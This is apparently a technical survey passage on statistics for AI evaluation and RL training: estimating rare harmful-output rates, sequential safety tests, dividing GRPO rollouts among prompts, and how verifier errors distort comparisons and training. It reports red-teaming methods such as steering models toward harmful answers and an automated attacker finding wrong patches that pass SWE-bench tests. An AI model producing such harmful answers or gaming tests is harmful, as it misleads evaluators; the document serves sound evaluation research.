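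Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the second model by pushing the tested model towards harmful answers with a vector added to its internal activations. They keep it close to the original, for example by switching back to the original after a few tokens. On 313 harmful requests and five small open models, this method matched direct sampling's estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

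Their direct sampling also shows that the number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request. With 10,000, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It also assumes the altered model produces every kind of harmful response that the original can. If the altered model almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, even though it is correct on average. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which are too few to confirm the much smaller probabilities they also report, some below one in a billion.

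Evaluators can also use importance sampling to choose inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which inputs are likely to cause errors, samples more of them, and corrects for the oversampling by weighting the results. The method reached relative standard errors of about 1% for models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. It requires a known input distribution because the weights depend on it.

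When failures vary in severity, a team can estimate the probability of the worst ones in stages. For example, a probability of 1 in 1,000 can be split into three stages with probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which is easy to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RareTrap, which keeps the prompts that produced the most severe responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats this until it reaches the target severity. RareTrap needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. But its prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

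### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A fixed test wastes runs on policies that are obviously dangerous. Sequential tests, which *Asymptotic e-processes* (2026) traces to Wald's work in 1945, can stop early, as LUCB does. Wald's test compares two rates chosen in advance. For 1 in 1,000 (safe) and 2 in 1,000 (unsafe), it works as follows:

1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After a failure, add $\ln(0.002/0.001) \approx 0.693$. After a clean run, subtract $\ln(0.999/0.998) \approx 0.001$.
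3. Call the policy unsafe if the score reaches $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, and safe if it reaches $-2.94$.

Both error rates are then about 5%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs nearly 16,000 runs. The sequential test takes about 8,600 runs on average if the policy's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and 6,900 if it is 2 in 1,000. It takes about 250 runs to reject a policy that fails 2% of the time. A policy that never fails passes after 2,940 runs, almost the same as the rule of three gives.

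The test assumes independent runs with a constant failure rate. It also has no fixed maximum length, so a team with a deadline needs a rule for policies on which the test hasn't reached a decision by then. Tests based on betting, such as the one in PACE, are more flexible. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses them to limit false alarms even when the auditor picks each new case based on earlier results. But when a team knows in advance when it will check the results, a test designed for those checks can detect a real difference more often, as *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out.

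### Forecasting failures beyond the test

A team may also want to know about failures that are too rare to appear in any test it can afford. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour, even if no sampled response shows it. They then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries:

1. Estimate the probability $p$ of the behaviour for each query.
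2. Convert each $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between $\psi$ and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as 1 in 100,000.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Extending the line applies the same factor to every further tenfold increase, so the most dangerous query in 100,000 has $-\ln p \approx 4.1$, or a probability of 1.7%.

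Small measurement errors grow in the forecast. If the team had measured about 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast would have been 0.3%. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real queries, that the test is large enough to reach the tail, and that the tail is of the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling but doesn't count other ways of giving the same instructions.

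They also used the forecasts to allocate a budget. A team looking for dangerous queries could generate many with a cheap model or fewer with a more capable one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better in most cases. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

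The largest deployments in these experiments had 500,000 queries, while popular models receive billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but did not test it. They also did not study users who change their queries in response to the model. Such changes would break the assumption that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution.

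## How should rollouts be divided among prompts in reinforcement learning?

A reinforcement-learning run uses its budget on rollouts, the complete responses the model writes for each training prompt. A verifier marks each rollout correct or incorrect, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Most runs give every prompt the same number of rollouts, although the model may solve one prompt nearly always and another almost never.

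### From rewards to an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, works as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts, and have the current model write $n$ rollouts for each.
2. Give each rollout a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not.
3. Calculate each rollout's advantage by subtracting the average reward of its group and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
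4. Adjust the model so that the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those in rollouts with negative advantages become less likely, in proportion to the advantage.
5. Repeat with a new batch and the updated model.

An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict rewards and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the rollouts for the same prompt, which saves memory but requires several rollouts per prompt. Like PPO, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability further once that probability has changed by more than a set percentage.

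Two variants change step 3. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. (It also drops an adjustment for the length of the response.) RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. With $r_j$ for the reward of rollout $j$ and $\bar r$ for the group average, the advantages are

$$A_j^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_j - \bar r, \qquad A_j^{\text{RLOO}} = r_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(r_j - \bar r).$$

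If one of four rollouts is correct, its advantage is 1.73 in GRPO, 0.75 in Dr. GRPO and 1 in RLOO. Each incorrect rollout has an advantage of −0.58, −0.25 and −0.33, respectively. GRPO gives rare successes much more weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A single success in 16 rollouts has an advantage of 3.87 in GRPO but only 0.94 in Dr. GRPO.

### Groups that give no update

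If every rollout in a group has the same reward, each reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero, so there is no update. For a prompt with success rate $p$, this happens when all the rollouts succeed or all fail, so its probability is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

| Success rate | 4 rollouts | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
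| 2% or 98% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 27% |

A prompt with a small success rate $p$ needs about $0.69/p$ rollouts for an even chance of producing both a success and a failure, which is 35 rollouts at 2% and roughly 690 at 0.1%. Prompts with low success rates are common. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Llama 3.2 3B to 4,000 training problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and more than 28% were still unsolved after four rollouts.

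A run can discard groups of rollouts that all received the same reward, as the GRPO variant DAPO does, but only after generating them. Allocation methods instead try to predict which prompts should get more rollouts.

### Minimizing the noise in the update

One approach is to make each update as precise as possible. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do this with a method called VIP. The gradient of a rollout's log-probability is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely. VIP's analysis averages this gradient over the rollout's tokens and uses only its size, $Z_j$. The prompt's contribution to the update is then

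$$G = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n A_j Z_j.$$

Suppose the sizes are independent of the rewards and have variance $\sigma_Z^2$. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the average size cancels out of $G$. For given rewards, the variance of $G$ is therefore $\sigma_Z^2\sum_j A_j^2/n^2$. Nguyen and colleagues score incorrect rollouts as −1 instead of 0, which makes the variance of a reward $4p(1-p)$. The squared Dr. GRPO advantages then add up to $(n-1)\,4p(1-p)$ on average. RLOO multiplies every advantage by $n/(n-1)$, so the two variances are

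$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p), \qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\text{RLOO}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\,4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p).$$

To use these formulas, VIP needs every prompt's success rate before it generates any rollouts. It repeats four steps:

1. Predict the success rates with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects prompts with similar text to have similar success rates. All predictions start at 50%.
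2. Choose the numbers of rollouts that minimize the total variance over the batch, within the budget and with at least three rollouts per prompt.
3. Generate the rollouts and update the model.
4. Replace the predictions for these prompts with their observed success rates, and adjust the predictions for similar prompts.

VIP treats $\sigma_Z$ as equal for all prompts, so for RLOO, step 2 makes $n-1$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, apart from the limits and rounding. This is Neyman allocation again, after setting aside one rollout for each prompt.

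### Three prompts and 48 rollouts

Suppose a batch has 48 rollouts to divide among three prompts with success rates of 50%, 10% and 2%. The values of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.14. If each prompt gets one rollout and the other 45 are divided in proportion to these values, the totals are 24.9, 15.4 and 7.7, which VIP rounds to 25, 15 and 8.

The table compares this allocation with equal shares and with the allocation that maximizes the expected number of prompts with mixed rewards.

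| Allocation | 50% prompt | 10% prompt | 2% prompt | Variance, relative to equal shares | Expected prompts with an update | Chance that the 2% prompt gives no update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1.00 | 2.09 | 72% |
| Minimum variance | 25 | 15 | 8 | 0.82 | 1.94 | 85% |
| Most prompts with an update | 7 | 20 | 21 | 1.98 | 2.21 | 65% |

A prompt's update can have low variance because it is usually zero, so low variance alone does not make the prompt's rollouts useful. The hardest prompt has low variance for this reason, since its rollouts nearly always fail. Minimizing variance therefore takes rollouts away from the prompt that is already least likely to give an update. In the Dr. GRPO formula, the variance is zero with a single rollout, because a rollout compared only with itself never gives an update.

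The argument for minimum variance is based on how much the next update can improve each prompt's success rate. If a small change to the model raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every prompt, each success rate rises in proportion to $p(1-p)$. The 50% prompt then gains about 13 times as much as the 2% prompt, so measuring its gradient accurately matters more.

The argument for favoring harder prompts is that they have more room to improve over the whole run. The 2% prompt can eventually gain 98 points, compared with 50 for the 50% prompt. But the model can't learn directly from a prompt it never solves. More rollouts increase the chance of getting a correct answer, though if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, a rare success may be a false positive.

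The better allocation depends largely on whether training on medium prompts also improves performance on hard ones. If it does, the hard prompts will become medium prompts without many rollouts of their own. Otherwise, a rule that keeps giving them a small share of rollouts may leave them unsolved.

VIP's predictions can make this worse. If all eight rollouts of the 2% prompt fail, VIP lowers its predicted success rate to almost zero and gives the prompt fewer rollouts next time. The minimum of three rollouts keeps the prompt in the run, but three rollouts give no update 94% of the time.

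### Are rewards and gradient sizes unrelated?

VIP's formulas assume that a rollout's reward is uncorrelated with the size of its gradient, and that products of rewards are uncorrelated with products of gradient sizes. Nguyen and colleagues tested the first assumption on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at three points in training, with 16 rollouts for each of 600 questions. At each point, they calculated the correlation for each question and combined the results into a single test. They found no significant correlation at any of the three points (p = 0.73, 0.11 and 0.22).

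This supports the assumption only weakly. Sixteen rollouts give a noisy estimate of a correlation, and a group with identical rewards has no defined correlation, so the test provides the least evidence about the easiest and hardest questions. It also doesn't check the condition on products, and it covers only one small model.

A deeper problem is that the size of a gradient doesn't include its direction. VIP's proof shows that, under its assumptions, the average value of $G$ is zero. But the average of the real update must be nonzero for training to improve the model, and it comes from the different directions in which correct and incorrect rollouts push the parameters.

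In the extreme case where a single parameter $x$ determines the success rate, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the reward completely determines each rollout's log-probability gradient, which is $1-p$ if the rollout is correct and $-p$ if it is incorrect. With rewards of 0 and 1, the RLOO update then equals the sample variance of the group's rewards.

The allocation that minimizes the variance of that update gives the three prompts about 13, 23 and 12 rollouts instead of 25, 15 and 8. The 50% prompt needs fewer because most of its groups have a sample variance close to 0.25 and so give almost the same update. A language model has billions of parameters and won't behave exactly like this, but the example shows that the best allocation can change a lot when gradients depend on rewards.

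### What VIP achieved

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, for two passes. The comparison runs gave every prompt the same number of rollouts, and VIP had the same total budget. These are the average accuracies over 32 answers per problem on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest:

| Model and method | 8 rollouts per prompt: equal | 8: VIP | 16 rollouts per prompt: equal | 16: VIP |
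|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Dr. GRPO | 7.9% | 9.2% | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, RLOO | 3.4% | 9.7% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Dr. GRPO | 19.0% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLOO | 18.0% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Dr. GRPO | 6.3% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RLOO | 8.2% | 9.5% | 6.9% | 7.7% |

VIP scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. On AIME 2025 it scored higher in seven, the same in two and lower in three, with an average gain of 1.3 points. VIP also helped Qwen2.5-3B learn to answer questions with a search tool. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several facts, VIP raised the model's share of exactly correct answers from 20% to 23.2% with Dr. GRPO and from 10.4% to 17.6% with RLOO. The predictions and allocation added about 1% to the training time.

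Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, and the equal-share results look unstable. With eight rollouts per prompt, RLOO's advantages are 8/7 of Dr. GRPO's, a constant factor that the optimizer largely cancels. Yet the 1.5B model scored 7.9% with Dr. GRPO and 3.4% with RLOO. A gap this large suggests that training runs or implementations varied a lot, so VIP's largest gains may come partly from unusually weak comparison runs.

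The same setting, RLOO on the 1.5B model, also provides some evidence on the dispute over hard prompts. Nguyen and colleagues tried giving more rollouts to prompts with lower predicted success rates. This scored 6.8% on AIME 2024, better than equal shares but worse than VIP's 9.7%. But a rule that favoured prompts with low variance, the opposite of VIP's, also beat equal shares, with 4.9%.

### Choosing one rollout at a time

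Moradi Kalarde and colleagues take results into account while the run is still generating a batch. Their method, AdaRoll-GRPO, starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for every prompt. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, it predicts that the next rollout will succeed with probability $\hat p = (s+1)/(s+f+2)$. It then chooses the prompt with the highest value of

$$\hat p\,V(\text{state after a success}) + (1-\hat p)\,V(\text{state after a failure}),$$

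where the state records the results so far for every prompt, and $V$ is the expected usefulness of the finished batch if all later choices are the best possible.

The method calculates $V$ before training by working backwards from finished batches, then stores the best choice for every state in a table. Looking up a choice during training takes almost no time, but the table grows quickly with the number of prompts and rollouts. The experiments with Llama 3.1 8B used four prompts and 16 rollouts on each processor, which gives about 735,000 possible states. Eight prompts and 32 rollouts would give more than two trillion states.

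The researchers tried six definitions of a useful batch, which they call training utilities. They tested each with GRPO on 14 combinations of model and dataset, using an average of eight rollouts per prompt. The last column shows the average gain in test accuracy over equal shares, calculated from their results:

| Training utility | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Smallest reward variance of any prompt | 4.2 |
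| Sum of the reward variances | 3.8 |
| Sum of all squared advantages | 2.9 |
| Number of prompts with a correct rollout | 2.8 |
| Smallest sum of squared advantages of any prompt | 2.1 |
| Whether every prompt has a correct rollout | 1.6 |

Reward variance here means the spread of rewards within a group. The method is designed to increase this spread because a group whose rewards are all equal gives no update. VIP is instead designed to reduce random variation in the update.

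The utilities lead to very different allocations. In GRPO, the squared advantages of a group with both successes and failures always add up to the number of rollouts in the group (or one less, depending on the formula for the standard deviation). The batch total therefore counts the rollouts in such groups. Once a prompt has produced a success and a failure, each further rollout adds to the total, which helps explain why this utility gave some prompts 32 rollouts and others none. Maximizing the smallest reward variance instead sends many rollouts to prompts that the model has solved every time, in search of a failure.

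With that utility, AdaRoll-GRPO beat equal shares in all 42 comparisons, which also included Dr. GRPO and DAPO. These are the results for GRPO, where LogiQA tests logical reasoning and CoLoTa tests common sense about obscure people and places:

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | LogiQA | CoLoTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.6 → 48.6% | 83.0 → 86.1% | 41.2 → 43.9% | 50.0 → 58.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.6 → 39.6% | 73.5 → 75.2% | 31.2 → 37.0% | 54.7 → 58.8% |
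| Gemma 3 4B | 63.2 → 68.0% | 86.4 → 88.9% | 42.1 → 45.2% | 66.5 → 77.7% |
| Qwen2-Math 1.5B | 56.2 → 57.4% | 77.8 → 77.9% | – | – |

The gains were larger on datasets with a wider mix of easy and hard questions, as expected if equal allocation wastes rollouts on very easy and very hard questions. Some individual gains are uncertain, though. The CoLoTa scores are all multiples of about 1/170, which implies a test set of only 170 questions. The standard error of an unpaired difference between two scores near 70% would then be about 5 points.

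Moradi Kalarde and colleagues also chose the utility by comparing scores on the test sets they used for the final results. The winner's curse may therefore slightly inflate the chosen utility's gains, but all six utilities beat equal shares on average. The researchers didn't compare AdaRoll-GRPO with VIP.

Deciding whether to sample more rollouts based on the rewards so far can also bias the group average, just as adaptive stopping biases a test score. For example, sampling a prompt with a 2% success rate until its group contains both a success and a failure gives an average group success rate of about 7%. VIP avoids this bias because it fixes each prompt's number of rollouts before seeing any of their rewards.

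### Spreading the budget over the whole run

VIP and AdaRoll-GRPO divide the budget of one batch at a time. But a run usually goes through its prompts several times, and each complete pass is an epoch. Zong, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training*, instead set one budget for all epochs. Their method also starts with every success rate equally likely, but it keeps each prompt's record from epoch to epoch. With $a$ equal to one plus the number of successes and $b$ equal to one plus the number of failures, the expected value of $p(1-p)$ is

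$$q = \frac{ab}{(a+b)(a+b+1)}.$$

A new prompt has a score of 0.167. Four successes in eight rollouts raise it to 0.227, while eight failures or eight successes lower it to 0.082. In this method, $N$ rollouts of a prompt over the whole run have a value of $1 - e^{-\eta q N}$, where $\eta$ sets how quickly further rollouts lose value.

In each epoch, the method compares each prompt's priority, an estimate of the value of one more rollout, with a threshold shared by all prompts. Prompts above the threshold get the maximum number of rollouts, and the others get none. The threshold rises when the run uses its budget too quickly and falls when the run uses it too slowly. A prompt's priority drops after it receives rollouts and recovers while it receives none, so the method can return to prompts it skipped.

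Zong, Wang and Jiang trained four models on DAPO-Math-17k with this method and with ordinary GRPO, under the same limit on total rollouts. The table shows average accuracy on three AIME contests and AMC 2023, an easier contest:

| Model | GRPO | Cross-epoch allocation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 46.8% | 50.1% |
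| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.1% | 30.7% |

The paper claims an improvement for every model on every contest, but the 7B model's score on one AIME contest fell from 12.5% to 11.9%. The gains may come from having more groups with mixed rewards. In the paper's analysis of the 1.5B model, the share of these groups fell sharply during GRPO training, probably because the model had learned to solve many of the prompts. The adaptive method kept that share higher.

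The paper also proves that, for a fixed score $q$, the gap between the allocation's value and the best possible value grows only with the square root of the number of epochs. But training is meant to change success rates, so the scores don't stay fixed. *CERO* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reworked version of the method from October, extends the theory to changing scores. It also gives results less weight as they age, because the model may now be able to solve a prompt that it couldn't solve a few epochs ago.

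In the October experiments, CERO gives each prompt it selects exactly eight rollouts, and it decides which prompts to select, how often to return to them and how many rollouts to use in each round. If the model fails a hard prompt 98% of the time, two visits of eight rollouts are about as likely to produce a mixed group as one visit of 16, since $0.98^8 \times 0.98^8 = 0.98^{16}$, and the model may also have improved between visits. With equal numbers of training responses, CERO had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks on all three models that Zong and colleagues tested. Over several training seeds, it also did better on average than versions that used rollouts at a constant rate or followed a preset schedule.

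### More rollouts per prompt or more prompts?

A run can also change the average group size. With $B_p$ prompts per update, $n$ rollouts of each and $M$ updates, the total number of rollouts is

$$C = B_p \times n \times M.$$

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied all three in experiments that took about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours. Most of the runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either an easy or a hard problem set. The model initially succeeded in 30% to 60% of its attempts at each easy problem and at most one in 16 attempts at each hard one.

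With 32 prompts per update, the best group size (the number of rollouts per prompt) rose with the total budget and then levelled off on both the easy and hard sets. Training with small groups improved faster at first because it allowed more updates, but it stopped improving sooner. On the easy set, groups of 512 eventually gave the best results, and larger groups, up to 2,048, did no better. On the hard set, the best size levelled off sooner, and 512 was already too many. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to large groups using many rollouts on problems that the model never solves.

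On easy problems, larger groups mainly increased the share for which all four test answers were correct, while on hard problems they increased the share for which at least one of the four was correct. A team that wants reliable answers may therefore need a different group size from one that wants the model to solve new problems.

When the number of rollouts per update is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Under this constraint, the best group size kept rising with the number of updates on the easy set, but on the hard set it fell at intermediate numbers of updates and then rose again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model first learns from a few hard problems, then needs more prompts to avoid overfitting to them, and later benefits from larger groups again. However, the differences on the hard set were small. Changing the group size moved the validation score by 3.1%, and changing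 the number of prompts moved it by 2.2%, compared with 9.2% and 1.9% on the easy set.

Theory about generalization, which means performance on prompts outside the training set, favours covering more prompts. For $m$ different prompts with $n$ rollouts each, suppose that a bound on the error has the form

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt m} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{mn}},$$

where $a$ reflects differences between prompts and $b$ reflects the randomness of the rollouts. If new prompts are free, a budget of $mn$ rollouts fixes the second term, while more prompts reduce the first. The best plan is then to use as few rollouts per prompt as the training method allows, which is two for GRPO. If a new prompt costs $c_x$ and a rollout costs $c_r$, the bound is smallest at

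$$n^* = \left(\frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{c_x}{c_r}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With $a = b$, a prompt that costs as much as eight rollouts should get four, and one that costs as much as 64 should get 16. The same trade-off between items and repeats in testing gave a square root instead of a 2/3 power, because the testing formula adds variances and this bound adds their square roots. The bound gives only a maximum for the error, not its actual size, so the exponent is a rough guide to how $n$ should grow with the cost of a prompt.

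Dividing a fixed number of rollouts among more prompts also produces more mixed groups. If a run uses 480 rollouts on prompts with a 2% success rate, 30 prompts with 16 rollouts each give 8.3 mixed groups on average, 60 with eight each give 9.0, and 240 with two each give 9.4. Larger groups make any one hard prompt more likely to give an update, but they don't produce more updates overall if other hard prompts are available.

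The experiments and the bound lead to different conclusions mainly because the number of prompts means something different in each. In the bound, $m$ is the number of different prompts in the whole run. Cheng and colleagues varied the number per update while training on a fixed set for many epochs. With 6,000 problems and 32 per update, one pass through the set takes 188 updates. Group size therefore doesn't change the number of different prompts used in a long run.

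The bound also ignores how training on one problem affects another. Cheng and colleagues found that even on the easy set, by the end of training the model could almost never solve some problems it had often solved at the start. For the same compute, groups of 128 left fewer such problems than groups of eight. This interference can't occur in a simple setting where each problem has its own parameters, and in that setting their theory favours more updates over larger groups.

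Cheng and colleagues' other results agree with the bound that having too few prompts limits the benefit of more rollouts. When they trained on only 500 problems, the best group size levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. They recommend large groups when a run can repeat its problems over many epochs, and suggest using more problems in each update when it can't.

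## Do more samples help when the evaluator itself is wrong?

The methods for dividing rollouts among prompts treat the verifier's verdicts as correct, but verifiers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these mistakes and their effects on training. In one audit, four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one. In another, an automated attacker looked for incorrect patches that passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified. When such mistakes are consistent, more samples can make the harm worse.

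### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose an evaluator scores a response out of 100. Its scores average $b$ points above the true quality, and single scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The error in the average of $m$ independent scores is $b$ plus a random part with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/m$. When we square this error, the cross term averages zero, which leaves

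$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

With $b = 4$ and $\sigma = 12$, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 12.6 points for one score, 5.7 for the average of nine and 4.2 for the average of 100. The two terms, $b^2$ and $\sigma^2/m$, are equal at $m = \sigma^2/b^2 = 9$. Repeats beyond the ninth can reduce the typical error by at most another 29%.

The limit is higher when the repeats share some of their random error, as several judges do if similar data shaped them all. If each pair of scores has a correlation of $r$, the expected squared error becomes

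$$b^2 + r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\,\sigma^2}{m}.$$

With $r = 0.25$, the error in the example can't fall below 7.2 points. Averaging $m$ correlated scores reduces random error as much as averaging $m/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent ones, which is never more than $1/r$. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided about two effective votes. By this formula, their correlation would be about 0.44, and an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones.

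### How fixed error rates shrink a difference

A verifier that returns correct or incorrect can fail in two ways. Its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false-negative rate $g$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If a candidate is truly right with probability $q$, the verifier accepts its answers at the rate

$$q(1-g) + (1-q)f = f + Jq, \qquad J = 1 - f - g.$$

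Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. If it is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

When both rates are the same for two candidates, a true difference of $\Delta$ between them appears as $J\Delta$. The number of evaluations needed therefore grows roughly as $1/J^2$. This is how many evaluations of each policy the team needs for a 95% chance of choosing a policy with a 65% success rate over one with 60%:

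| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Evaluations of each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 506 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 1,100 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.4 | 3,350 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 2,400 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 3,660 |

Error rates of 10% and 20% roughly double the number of samples needed. The last two rows have the same $J$ but differ because the variance depends on how often the verifier accepts. With many false positives, it accepts nearly 90% of these policies' answers, so its verdicts vary little.

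If the evaluator's mistakes are random from call to call, the team can also evaluate each answer several times. With error rates of 10% and 20%, a majority vote over three independent calls reduces the rates to 2.8% and 10.4%, which raises $J$ from 0.7 to 0.87. But a deterministic checker that rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2" will reject it on every call.

A team that knows the error rates can recover the true success rate by subtracting $f$ from the acceptance rate and dividing by $J$. This correction makes the reported rate right on average, but it also divides the standard error by $J$. Like shrinkage with equal noise, the correction can't change which policy ranks first.

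### When the errors favour one candidate

Like the judge that favoured long explanations, a verifier can put the worse policy first if its error rates differ between candidates. Suppose policy A is truly right 60% of the time and policy B 55%. The verifier rejects 10% of correct answers from both, but it accepts 5% of A's wrong answers and 25% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes look more convincing. The acceptance rates are

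$$A: 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 56\%, \qquad B: 0.55 \times 0.9 + 0.45 \times 0.25 \approx 61\%.$$

With 100 evaluations of each policy, the team picks the worse policy, B, 75% of the time, and with 2,000 it picks B 99.9% of the time. B's expected score is higher than A's when B's false-positive rate exceeds about 14%.

Correcting both scores with the same average error rates wouldn't help, since that leaves their order unchanged. The team has to measure the verifier's errors separately for each policy.

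An evaluator's error rate can differ a lot between candidates. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A team using it to compare the two models would overstate the strong model's lead. The team could also mistake a gain in persuasiveness for a gain in accuracy.

### Does a noisy verifier slow training or spoil it?

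Researchers disagree about how much verifier errors harm training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that random errors change how quickly a model learns but not where it ends up. For GRPO, they calculate how the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes over time:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_r}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether the model improves. By their estimate, training with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

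Training time therefore grows as $1/J$, while the number of samples needed to compare two policies grows as $1/J^2$. They differ because the equation for training time follows the average update and leaves out random variation around it. If that variation limits progress, as it may with few rollouts per update, training is likely to take longer than the $1/J$ scaling predicts.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. They used eight rollouts per prompt and five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

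| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when $J$ was positive, hardly changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. Every run stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment doesn't test whether noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones.

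False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$, probably because they weaken the first update more. By the equation, on a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, $J/\sigma_r$ is 1.56 with 70% false negatives and 0.68 with 70% false positives, so the first update is more than twice as strong with false negatives. With false positives, the few correct answers are mixed with many wrong answers that also earn a reward. False negatives did more harm in the comparison of policies with success rates of 60% and 65%, because most answers in that comparison were correct.

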